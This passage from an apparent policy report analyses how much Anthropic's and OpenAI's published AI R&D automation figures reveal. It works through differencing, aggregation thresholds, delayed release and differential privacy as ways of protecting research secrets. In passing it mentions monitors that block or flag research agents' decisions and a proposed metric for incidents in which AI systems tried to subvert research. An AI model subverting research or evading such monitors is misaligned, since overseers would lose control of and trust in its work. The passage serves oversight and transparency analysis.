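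This protection also prevents outsiders from checking the number. A share of "work" depends on how the company divides its work into tasks and how much each task counts. Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The figures on compute come from a single week, 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research and development. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and noted that some safety research needs more human expertise than compute. The reported figures do not include total compute.

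But the two percentages together are enough to calculate an upper limit on the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work. Call that share x. Safety work within it took 0.12x of all research compute, which cannot be more than the 0.06 that went to safety altogether. So if both percentages use the same definitions, x was at most about a half, and at least about half of Anthropic's research compute that week went to work that the company did not class as AI-driven.

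The figures on agents are more revealing. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that over 30,000 agents were at work at any one time, and Mint adds that they ran on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. If the billion decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour on average.

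Mint reported that a second monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Business Today reported that it flagged one to two in every thousand. If both figures describe the same transcripts, Anthropic's agents produced between 50 and 100 million of them a week. A competitor could use such numbers to estimate how much Anthropic spends on its own agents, but not to guess what the agents were working on.

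### OpenAI's account of its research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives more detail about how researchers work. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. For each eight-hour day a human worked, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, agents' total running time was less than humans' total working time.

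These figures are all per person, and OpenAI gives no total. But a reader can calculate a minimum for the average. If a tenth of the researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least 0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600 = $940 a day. A reader with a good estimate of the number of researchers can multiply it by $940 to get a daily minimum for the whole organisation.

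OpenAI discloses less about the experiments themselves. It reports that in August 2026, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but its text gives no count. It also notes that available compute had grown significantly, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI tools. Another analysis sorts the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output. Because the breakdown is by type of task, it would look the same whichever ideas the researchers were pursuing.

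A chart of how often agents succeed leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Whatever its purpose, this rule also hides the results of a small team. The post promises continued openness "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information".

One passage gives away more than it states. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model at the time, because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The rise made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and O the allocation to all others, then:

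0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads before the restriction, and about 11 per cent afterwards. Neither share appears in OpenAI's text. The earlier share is probably not typical, because OpenAI had already restricted its training systems on 20 July, and most of the Astra-class work between then and 6 August tested safety and security improvements.

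The same method works on the invented records. Suppose the company announces only that C's staff doubled and B's fell by two-thirds, while A, D and the total stayed the same. The gain in C must equal the loss in B, so B had 1.5 times as many researcher-weeks as C in quarter 1. Several percentage changes together can reveal the directions' relative sizes, even if the company never publishes the amounts.

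Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, drew another inference on the day the post appeared, from its chart of daily spending by the median researcher. Spending was level at around $150 to $165 into July, then climbed steeply to about $600 by late August. His "best guess" was that staff gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the chart revealed when OpenAI launched the model internally.

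He may be wrong, because the new restrictions also changed how researchers worked in those weeks. The chart measures dollars, so it would also rise if researchers did the same work with a more expensive model. But he needed only a dated chart and a later product release to make the inference, with no inside knowledge or special skill. The case is much like the Gmail outage that Reiss and colleagues described in 2012. A competitor could use the date to estimate how long OpenAI tests a model internally before selling it.

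### Percentages without totals

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish percentages, rates per person and short samples of their research, but neither gives a total for compute. Both share figures on agents more freely, and Anthropic gives totals for these. Chan and colleagues rated the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, and the two companies have released only small parts of it: the share that went to safety in one week, and the changes in one kind of training over a few weeks. Neither company breaks its published figures down by research direction. The totals for compute spending came from journalists who saw investor documents or from disclosures required by a stock exchange.

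So far, people have used the companies' own posts to infer the scale of their work and the timing of a launch, but not a training method or an abandoned idea. This is mild evidence that such summaries don't leak algorithmic secrets, though a competitor that had found something valuable would have no reason to say so. It isn't evidence about detailed records, because the companies chose what to release. Toner and colleagues say public knowledge of research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

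Publishing a percentage also hides the amount only until somebody finds the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Denain and Wu expect stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic to provide more such figures. If a prospectus showed, for instance, that Anthropic spent $10 billion on research compute in 2026, readers could estimate that an average week came to about $190 million, and the 6 per cent for safety in the July week to about $12 million, without Anthropic publishing anything more about that week.

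## How much does aggregation hide?

Aggregation means publishing totals or averages instead of individual entries. A company can aggregate its own records over research directions, teams or weeks, so that readers see how much research it does but not which ideas it is backing. Several companies can also pool their figures, so that readers see the combined figures but not each company's. Pooled figures can reveal more to the contributors than to other readers, because each contributor can subtract its own data from the total.

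### Totals inside one company

Suppose the company in the invented records publishes only its totals: 100 researcher-weeks in each quarter, 140 completed experiments in quarter 1 and 198 in quarter 2. A rival can't tell that C's staff doubled or that B lost two-thirds of its staff. The totals would be the same if nobody had moved and every direction had become 41 per cent faster, which also makes them misleading as a measure of uplift. The rival has no reason to raise its estimate of C's chances above 20 per cent, and may not know that C exists.

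One more figure can undo much of this. Suppose the company adds that AI tools made every direction 10 per cent faster. The 198 experiments then correspond to 180 at the old speed, compared with 140 the quarter before. Staff time did not change, so the other 40 must come from a shift towards directions with quicker experiments. If a former employee has told the rival that one direction used to complete three experiments per researcher-week and the others one, the rival can calculate how many researcher-weeks, s, that direction had in quarter 2:

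3s + (100 − s) = 180, so s = 40

The same equation with 140 gives 20 for quarter 1. The rival has used two totals, a percentage and hearsay to work out that C doubled.

A company could also publish figures for groups of directions, and how much this hides depends on the grouping. If it combines A with C and B with D, staffing goes from 60 to 80 researcher-weeks in one group and from 40 to 20 in the other, so readers can see that people moved. If it combines B with C and A with D, both groups have 50 researcher-weeks in both quarters, so the staffing figures don't show the move. But in quarter 2 the number of completed experiments rises by 10 per cent in A and D and by 59 per cent in B and C (from 90 to 143) with the same staffing, so a careful reader would suspect that people within B and C had switched to quicker work.

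Official statisticians have the same problem when they publish business data. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a manual for US government agencies, says that survey managers generally use their judgement when combining categories, and that combining them usually cannot remove every unsafe figure from a table.

### Recovering a hidden figure by subtraction

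Differencing means subtracting one known figure from another to recover a hidden one. Suppose the company publishes its overall totals in a blog post and later gives investors a more detailed account, which includes totals for A, B and D together but leaves out C because it is too sensitive. Someone with both documents could subtract the combined totals for A, B and D from the overall totals to recover the totals for C.

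| | Researcher-weeks, Q1 | Researcher-weeks, Q2 | Completed, Q1 | Completed, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four directions | 100 | 100 | 140 | 198 |
| A, B and D | 80 | 60 | 80 | 66 |
| Difference (C) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 132 |

Anyone who has both documents can calculate the exact staffing and output of C, the one direction the company tried to hide, even though both documents look harmless. B is safer because the rival knows only that A, B and D lost a total of 20 researcher-weeks.

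The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, gives a similar example. A table shows production of €56,600 million for a sector and hides the figure for one of its three subsectors. The other two produced €47,600 million and €8,002 million, so the hidden figure must be €998 million. The usual remedy is to hide a second subsector's figure too, which statisticians call secondary suppression. The office could instead withhold the sector total, but that is the figure many readers most need.

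In the invented records, the company could publish the quarter 2 figures for A, D and the total, and hide those for B and C. A reader could then work out only that B and C had 50 researcher-weeks between them, so C could have had anything from 0 to 50. Hiding B would not protect C if the company had closed B, because B's figure would be zero and the whole remainder would be C's staffing. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology rules out zeros as secondary suppressions for this reason.

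Totals over time are open to the same attack. Suppose the company publishes C's staffing every week as a total for the previous 13 weeks, to smooth out short-term changes. If C is a new direction, the first total is its staffing in week 1, and the second total minus the first is its staffing in week 2. From week 14 on, each new total adds a week and drops one that the rival has already worked out, so the rival can recover every week of C's history. The company can avoid this by publishing totals only for fixed quarters that don't overlap.

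To prevent differencing, a company has to check each new figure against everything already public, including figures it did not release, because a journalist's report or a former employee's recollection can supply the missing number.

### Totals across companies

When AI developers pool their figures, the contributors themselves are the most interested in one another's numbers. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, the online version of the European handbook's chapter on business tables, gives the example of a region with only two mining companies. Each can subtract its own turnover from the regional total to find the other's. With three contributors, subtraction gives only the sum of the other two, so statistical offices normally require at least three.

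A minimum of three contributors is enough only if nobody knows more than one contribution. sdcTools gives an example in which three of four companies pool their figures to work out the fourth's, but says it is more likely that an outsider, such as a financial adviser to all three, already knows their figures. A cloud provider that rents computing power to several AI developers might similarly know several contributions. Some contributions may also be public, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's research compute spending already is, and anyone could subtract those from an industry total.

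How much a total hides depends on the sizes of its contributors as well as their number. In another of sdcTools' examples, a region has 51 mining companies, but one of them accounts for 99 per cent of the turnover. The regional total is therefore a very good estimate of that company's turnover.

### The p-percent rule

Statistical offices use the p-percent rule to test for this kind of approximate disclosure. A total is unsafe if what remains after removing the two largest contributions is less than p per cent of the largest. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions, the total is unsafe when:

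X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The rule concerns the two largest contributors because the second-largest can make the closest estimate of another contributor's figure. It subtracts its own contribution from the total and is left with X − x₂, which the largest contribution cannot exceed. This estimate is too high by the amount that the smaller companies contributed, so it is nearly right if they contributed very little.

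Suppose p is 15 and five companies contribute 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 10. The three smallest contributions add up to 3, which is above the threshold of 0.6 (15 per cent of 4), so the total passes. By subtracting its own contribution, the second-largest company can work out only that the largest contributed at most 7, which is 75 per cent too high. If three companies instead contribute 5, 4 and 0.5, the smallest contribution is below the threshold of 0.75, so the total fails. The second-largest company could then work out that the largest contributed at most 5.5, which is only 10 per cent too high.

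The US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis were using the rule in 2005, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. The committee's derivation assumes that before publication a company can estimate a rival's figure only to within 100 per cent. AI developers can probably do better, given how much outsiders such as Epoch AI have worked out from press reports and satellite images. A stricter version, the pq rule, takes such knowledge into account. In the five-company example, suppose the second-largest company can already estimate the three smallest contributions, which add up to 3, to within 20 per cent. Its error is at most 0.6, so it can estimate the largest contribution to within the same amount, which is exactly 15 per cent of that contribution. If it could estimate the three smallest any more closely, the total would be unsafe to publish.

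sdcTools insists that a statistical office keep the value of p secret. If the second-largest company in the example knows that p is 15 and that the total passed, it also knows that 7 is at least 15 per cent too high. The largest contribution is therefore at most 7/1.15, or about 6.1. Secrecy could be awkward for AI companies, which would probably want to know how strong the protection was before they agreed to contribute. They are also the rivals who could exploit the answer.

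### The antitrust safety zone

US competition authorities once published thresholds for data that competitors exchange. In a 1993 policy statement on health care, revised in 1996, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that, absent extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey of prices or pay if a third party managed it and the data were more than three months old. At least five providers also had to contribute to each published statistic, with none accounting for more than 25 per cent of it, and recipients had to be unable to identify any one provider's prices or pay. Companies in all industries came to rely on the statement, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*.

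The authorities wanted to stop competitors from using a survey to coordinate prices or wages, whereas an AI company wants to stop its competitors from copying its research. But in both cases, the survey's manager has to publish something useful without letting one contributor work out another contributor's figure.

The 25 per cent limit is much stricter than the p-percent rule with p at 15. If no contribution exceeds a quarter of the total, the two largest make up at most half, and the others make up at least half. The others therefore add up to at least twice the largest contribution, whereas the p-percent rule requires them to add up to only 15 per cent of it. With exactly five contributors, the average share is 20 per cent, so the largest can be at most a quarter bigger than the average, although one of the five may be very small.

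The table applies both tests to four sets of contributions, leaving aside the safety zone's conditions on age and management.

| Contributions | Left after the two largest | 15% of the largest | p-percent rule | Largest share | Five contributors, none above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | Pass | 40% | Fail |
| 5, 4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Fail | 53% | Fail |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.3 | Pass | 33% | Fail |
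| 2.4, 2.2, 2, 1.8, 1.6 | 5.4 | 0.36 | Pass | 24% | Pass |

The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in February 2023, calling them outdated. American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* reported that the department considered them too permissive on information sharing. The Federal Trade Commission had not yet withdrawn them when Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Withdraws “Safety Zones” for Information Sharing and Other Collaborations* (2023) appeared three days later, but it did so that July. The Justice Department said it would not replace the guidance and pointed companies to its recent enforcement actions, according to the National Law Review.

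Companies therefore have to work out the limits from individual cases, such as the Justice Department's settlement with Agri Stats, which collected data from chicken producers and sold reports back to them. Frier Levitt's *What the DOJ Agri Stats Settlement Means for Healthcare Information Exchanges* considers the settlement relevant to exchanges designed around the old conditions.

Despite the withdrawal, the old thresholds are still a reasonable guide to how well a total hides its parts. But AI developers who exchanged research data among themselves could no longer count on them for legal protection. A government survey might be less of a problem. Even under the old policy, the authorities said that public surveys not initiated by providers might raise no competitive concerns, while exchanges of future prices were very likely to be anticompetitive. By analogy, reporting last year's compute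 would probably be legally safer for developers than reporting next year's plans.

### Could today's developers form a safe total?

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates". They suggest starting with four metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of research spending.

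In such a system, a government could collect each company's figures and publish only the totals, which would protect the companies from each other but not from officials. Alternatively, an independent body could add up the figures and give the government only the result. That would reassure companies that fear regulation, but officials could not check any company's figure against its records. An industry body might take on this role. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, already want such bodies to share information publicly on trends and risks in the automation of AI research.

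The number of contributors would be a problem in either case. Chan and colleagues cite the safety frameworks of four frontier companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Four is too few for the old antitrust safety zone. Adding Meta would make five, but a single refusal would bring the group below the minimum. A total of the five companies' compute would also fall outside the zone if one company accounted for more than 25 per cent of it. The p-percent rule is much easier to satisfy, since even three companies of equal size pass it with p at 15, so today's developers could probably produce a total that meets it.

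Including Chinese developers would increase the number of participants, although they would have little reason to report to a US agency. But if the published figures included one total for all developers and another for American ones, and only one Chinese company took part, anyone could find that company's figure by subtraction. This kind of differencing also works when a company joins or leaves the survey while the others' figures stay much the same.

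Averages of percentages need particular care. Suppose three companies report compute's share of their research spending and the simple average is 80 per cent. A company whose share is 60 per cent can work out that the other two add up to 180. Since neither can be above 100, both must be between 80 and 100, so the company knows each rival's figure to within 20 percentage points.

Totals that are each safe to publish can also reveal a single company's change when compared over time. Suppose the largest of the five companies in the first example raises its compute from 4 to 6 while the others stay the same. The total goes from 10 to 12, and both totals pass the p-percent rule. But one company accounts for the whole increase, and a reader who has seen news of its new data centre can guess which one. The increase itself would fail the rule, because nothing would remain after removing the largest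 contribution.

Chan and colleagues raise a separate objection, that totals can mislead if companies define their categories differently. One developer might count generating training data as experimentation while another counts it as post-training, and an outsider could not detect the inconsistency from the total. Standard definitions would help, but they would also make a company's figure easier for a rival to interpret if it leaked.

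A total may reveal a valuable idea even if it hides every company's figure. Suppose five developers of equal size each spend 10 per cent of their compute on post-training. Four of them discover something that makes post-training more worthwhile and raise their share to 20 per cent, so the industry average rises to 18. The fifth, still at 10, can calculate that the others now average 20 and conclude that it has missed something. The post-training total easily passes the p-percent rule, and no company accounts for more than 25 per cent of it. Statistical rules protect the identity of whoever supplied a figure, but a rival looking for ideas may not care which company had them first. The developers are protected mainly by the breadth of the category. Post-training covers many techniques, so the fifth developer would know only the general area of the discovery, whereas a total for one particular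 technique would reveal which technique was involved.

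## How long must release be delayed?

Delayed release means withholding data for a set time so that the secrets in it lose value. Unlike aggregation, it can eventually give readers the full records. But it works only if the secrets lose value faster than the data does. For example, a job log that is safe to publish only after ten years would not help anyone who wants to know how much AI is speeding up research now.

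### How long secrets last

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the shelf life of secrets at anywhere from weeks to years, but they don't estimate it for particular techniques. Nobody appears to have measured it. The available evidence is about the general pace of progress and how quickly developers catch up with each other.

Researchers often measure the pace of algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year for language models from 2012 to 2023, so the compute needed halved about every eight months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimated a sixfold fall each year, or a halving every 4.6 months. Their calculation depends on how much a model gains from extra compute, and their estimates of this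 gain varied widely across the three families of Llama models they used. Their range therefore runs from no progress to a fiftyfold fall each year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Its median estimate is 16-fold a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could alter them by nearly a factor of ten, and most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

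These rates show how long a lead a secret gives. They don't show directly how fast the secret ages, because a technique may go on saving compute after the rest of the field has improved. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a secret that halves compute gives a lead of about eight months, the time a rival would need to make up the difference through ordinary progress. A secret with a compute efficiency of 1.2, like the change in the Reflection AI example, gives a lead of about two months at that rate, or about five weeks if the compute needed falls sixfold a year.

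A few ideas save much more compute than most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed features one at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features made less than a twofold difference, but they estimate that switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. At a rate of threefold a year, that is about four years of progress.

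They also examine a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Influential guidance from 2020 recommended too little data, and a paper corrected it in 2022. It is unclear how many developers followed the old guidance, but a developer that spotted the error immediately could have had an advantage for up to two years.

### How quickly others catch up

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, provides another rough measure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

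The true gap may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

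Catching up doesn't prove that the follower has learned the leader's secret. It may have discovered the technique independently, hired someone who knew it or received a leak. It may also have used distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Or it may have reached the same score by a different method, in which case the original secret still has some value.

Epoch also measures from a model's release, but a job log records the research done before then. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that leading models spend months inside the company before release. If a technique appears in the log three months before launch and open models catch up four months after launch, the secret has lasted seven months, not four.

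The rivals best able to use a secret may be closer behind the leader than open models are. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. That spread is about four months of progress at most, and the gap between companies ranked next to each other would be shorter.

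### What delay would achieve if value halved every four months

Suppose a secret loses half its value every h months. After t months, the fraction left is:

V(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 4 months, 59 per cent is left after three months and 12.5 per cent after twelve. Three months was the minimum age for data under the old antitrust safety zone. The four-month figure comes from the gap between open and closed models and is only an illustration. The table shows how much the results depend on h. The first and third rows use the halving times for compute from MIRI and from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and the last row uses a guess for information that ages slowly.

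| Value halves every | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Time until 10% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 49% | 24% | 6% | 10 months |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% | 13 months |
| 8 months | 77% | 59% | 35% | 27 months |
| 24 months | 92% | 84% | 71% | 80 months |

The smooth curve is also unrealistic for a single secret, which may keep nearly all its value until somebody publishes it and then lose almost all of it in a day. In that case, the curve is an average over many secrets. After twelve months, seven out of eight are worthless and the eighth still has its full value. A company that publishes a year-old log covering eight valuable techniques should expect to give away one that still matters, and it may not know which one.

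### What old records still reveal

Negative results may stay useful to competitors for longer than successes. A success usually ends up in a product, where competitors can study it, but developers have little reason to announce a failure. If nobody else has tried an idea, a two-year-old record of its failure can still spare a rival from testing it. But the record also becomes less reliable with time, since an idea that failed on the models of two years ago might work on larger ones.

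A long series of old records can also reveal how a company chooses which research directions to expand. To estimate direction C's chances, the rival had to guess how often the company expands directions that work and how often it expands directions that fail. Suppose the company publishes five years of old records covering 50 directions, and later products show that 10 of them worked. If the records show that the company expanded 8 of the 10 that worked and 4 of the 40 that failed, the rival can calculate rates of 80 and 10 per cent. It can apply these rates to any recent staffing figure it obtains, even if every technique in the old records is common knowledge.

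The company could reduce this risk by publishing separate samples of old work instead of a continuous history. Its habits may also change, especially if AI agents start to influence which research directions it expands.

### How much the secrets are worth

How long a delay is justified depends on what a rival would gain, and people disagree about this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights are in certain respects more valuable than a finished model. A thief can use a stolen training method in every later generation of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who had obtained the technique before its publication could have made every language model they trained much more usable.

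The gain may be largest for a thief with a lot of compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they trained better models with more compute. The 77-fold figure comes from extending that trend beyond the models they tested. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances also took a lot of compute to develop and validate, so stealing one could save a rival those experiments.

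Theft can also save more time than imitation. An AI Frontiers article argues that a country that wants to lead, not just follow closely, would have to steal models while they are still internal. It reports that in 2023 a hacker gained access to OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers designed models.

On the other hand, a gap of a few months between developers suggests that most secrets give a developer a lead of only a few months. Transformers and the corrected division of compute, which account for most of the gains reconstructed by Gundlach and colleagues, did not stay secret for long because their inventors published them. If much of the progress comes from better data, a rival would also need the datasets, which a job log doesn't contain.

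Past techniques may have spread faster than new ones will if companies now publish less. The transformer spread quickly because anyone could read about it, but a comparable discovery today might stay inside one company. The four-month gap in 2026 suggests that secrecy has not held followers back much so far, but it reflects many techniques combined, so it can't show how long one exceptional secret would last.

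Wider diffusion might also benefit society. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast techniques that improve medical reasoning with techniques that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. They call the choice between spreading and controlling methods that improve AI in general "highly contested". A company will probably want a delay either way, because it bears the commercial loss even if everyone else gains. A government deciding whether to require earlier release has to consider both effects.

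### What readers lose by waiting

Anthropic's automation index shows how quickly productivity data can go out of date. The share of work that Claude led rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the six months to August. With a six-month delay, the public would have seen the first figure in August, when the share was already 26 per cent. With a three-month delay, they would have seen the figure for May, which Mint doesn't give. It would have been about 13 per cent if the share rose in a straight line, and about 5 per cent or less if it grew by the same factor every month.

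Over those six months the share doubled at least every five or six weeks on average, while a secret in the halving model takes four months to lose half its value. Delay was therefore not worthwhile for this figure, especially since a single percentage contains little that a rival could copy. The share can't keep growing at that rate, because fewer than two more doublings would take it to 100 per cent.

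Late information could have serious consequences. Toner and colleagues describe increasingly automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts at their workshop disagreed about how likely that was. A government that learned about a dramatic acceleration six months late would have lost much of its time to prepare.

Public benchmarks can only partly replace current internal records. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. Internal records could help identify the genuine alarms if they were released in time. Benchmarks also generally cover released models,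 so they can miss an acceleration inside a company that has not yet reached its released models.

Recent delays have been too short to protect much. Anthropic published its index 17 days after the end of the month it covered, as Campbell reported, and its compute figures 59 days after the end of the July week they came from. OpenAI's post of 6 September included spending up to late August. In the halving model, a secret still keeps about 71 per cent of its value after 59 days. The companies protected themselves mainly by publishing little detail.

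How often a company publishes also matters. If it reports each quarter's figures two months after the quarter ends, the newest public data is five months old by the time the next report appears.

### Staged release

Staged release gives the same records to different readers at different times. An auditor gets the detailed entries immediately, a government soon afterwards, and the public once most of the secrets are out of date. Meanwhile, the company can publish percentages and other summaries that reveal little about its methods.

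The table applies the four-month halving model to this arrangement, using invented probabilities that a rival obtains the records. The expected loss is each probability multiplied by the remaining value.

| Reader | Delay | Value left | Chance that a rival obtains the records | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | None | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Government | 1 month | 84% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Public | 12 months | 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |

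The company loses at most about 18 per cent of the secrets' original value, compared with 100 per cent if it publishes immediately. If the public waits 24 months instead of 12, the maximum loss falls to about 7 per cent. Most of that loss comes from the government's copy, so a longer public delay would do little to reduce it.

Early access for an auditor also makes the later release more trustworthy. A company that holds its records for a year could alter them before releasing them. If the auditor keeps a secure copy, or a digital fingerprint that would expose any change, readers can check that the released entries are the originals.

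METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of release in stages. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks of agents used inside four companies between 16 February and 16 March. It first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose, it wrote a public report, which appeared in May. The roughly two months between the assessment and the public report included this writing and approval, so they are not evidence of how long the companies thought release had to be delayed to protect their secrets.

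### Ending a delay early

A fixed delay could keep the public uninformed during the acceleration that the records are supposed to reveal, so the rules could name events that end the delay early. One might be a sharp rise in automation, such as the AI-led share doubling within three months to more than 10 per cent. Anthropic's figures would have met that condition by August at the latest, no matter how the growth was spread over the six months. A serious incident involving research agents could also end the delay.

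The early release need not include everything. For a sudden rise in automation, the public needs the new percentage and the evidence that it is real, but not the job log for each research direction. The auditor is probably the best person to decide whether the condition for early release has been met, because the company would have a reason to define its categories so that it was never met.

The company could also end the delay when a secret becomes public, since there is nothing left to protect. But the timing of the release can reveal what the records are about. If the company releases direction C's records on the day a competitor publishes a paper on model compression, readers will conclude that C was about compression. They can then look through the records for what the company tried next. Releasing several directions together on a fixed date would make it harder to tell what each one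 was about.

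## Can differential privacy protect a company's research secrets?

With differential privacy, a company could add random noise to its figures and publish them straight away instead of delaying them. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely depends on any one protected unit, such as a person or an experiment. The guarantee still holds when a reader combines the result with other published figures, so it resists the subtraction attacks that make totals risky. But it only hides what each unit contributes, and a research secret is usually a pattern across many units, which the published figures could still reveal.

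### The definition and the noise

Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, define the guarantee by comparing two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra row. K is a method that publishes a result and involves some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

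Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing any one row can make a result at most e^ε times more likely, where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a reader can learn almost nothing about any one row. At 1 it is about 2.7, so a reader who starts with even odds on whether a row is in the data could become at most 73 per cent sure either way. Dwork and colleagues call the choice of epsilon "a social question" and tend to think of values from 0.01 to about 1.1. The calculations below use 1, which is near the weak end of that range.

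The usual way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The company first works out the figure's sensitivity, which is the most that one row can change it. It then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero, with scale:

b = sensitivity / ε

The probability of a noise value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). If one row shifts the true figure by the full sensitivity, the probability of any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b), which is e^ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b, or about 1.4b.

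### One experiment, one researcher or one direction

The company has to decide what counts as a row. This is the privacy unit, and the amount of noise depends heavily on it.

Suppose the unit is one experiment. In quarter 2 of the invented records, the company completed 198 experiments, and adding or removing one changes the total by 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the published total is within 3 of the truth 95 per cent of the time. The company could also publish a count for each direction at the same epsilon, because each experiment belongs to only one direction. A rival might then read that direction C had 61 completed experiments in quarter 1 and 131 in quarter 2, when the true figures are 60 and 132. The noise hides whether any particular experiment took place, but it doesn't hide C's growth, which is what the rival wants to know.

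If the unit is one researcher, the company might publish researcher-weeks for each direction. One person can contribute up to 13 in a quarter, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 18. C's staffing rose from 20 to 40 researcher-weeks, but the noise in the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of 26, so a rival could easily miss the doubling. The noise hides this change only because the company is tiny. In a company a hundred times larger, the same shift would add 2,000 researcher-weeks, and the noise would be no greater.

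To hide C itself, the company has to make a whole direction the unit. It also has to cap the number of experiments a direction can contribute, because otherwise the sensitivity has no limit. With a cap of 150, the noise has a standard deviation of about 212, more than the total of 198, and the published total would be negative about 13 per cent of the time.

A lower cap reduces the noise but distorts the total. With a cap of 50, the standard deviation falls to 71, but C counts for only 50 experiments in either quarter. The capped total falls from 130 in quarter 1 to 116 in quarter 2, although the true total rises from 140 to 198. The company could instead keep the cap at 150 and accept an epsilon of 10, which lowers the standard deviation to 21. But the guarantee would then allow a result to be up to 22,000 times more likely with C than without it.

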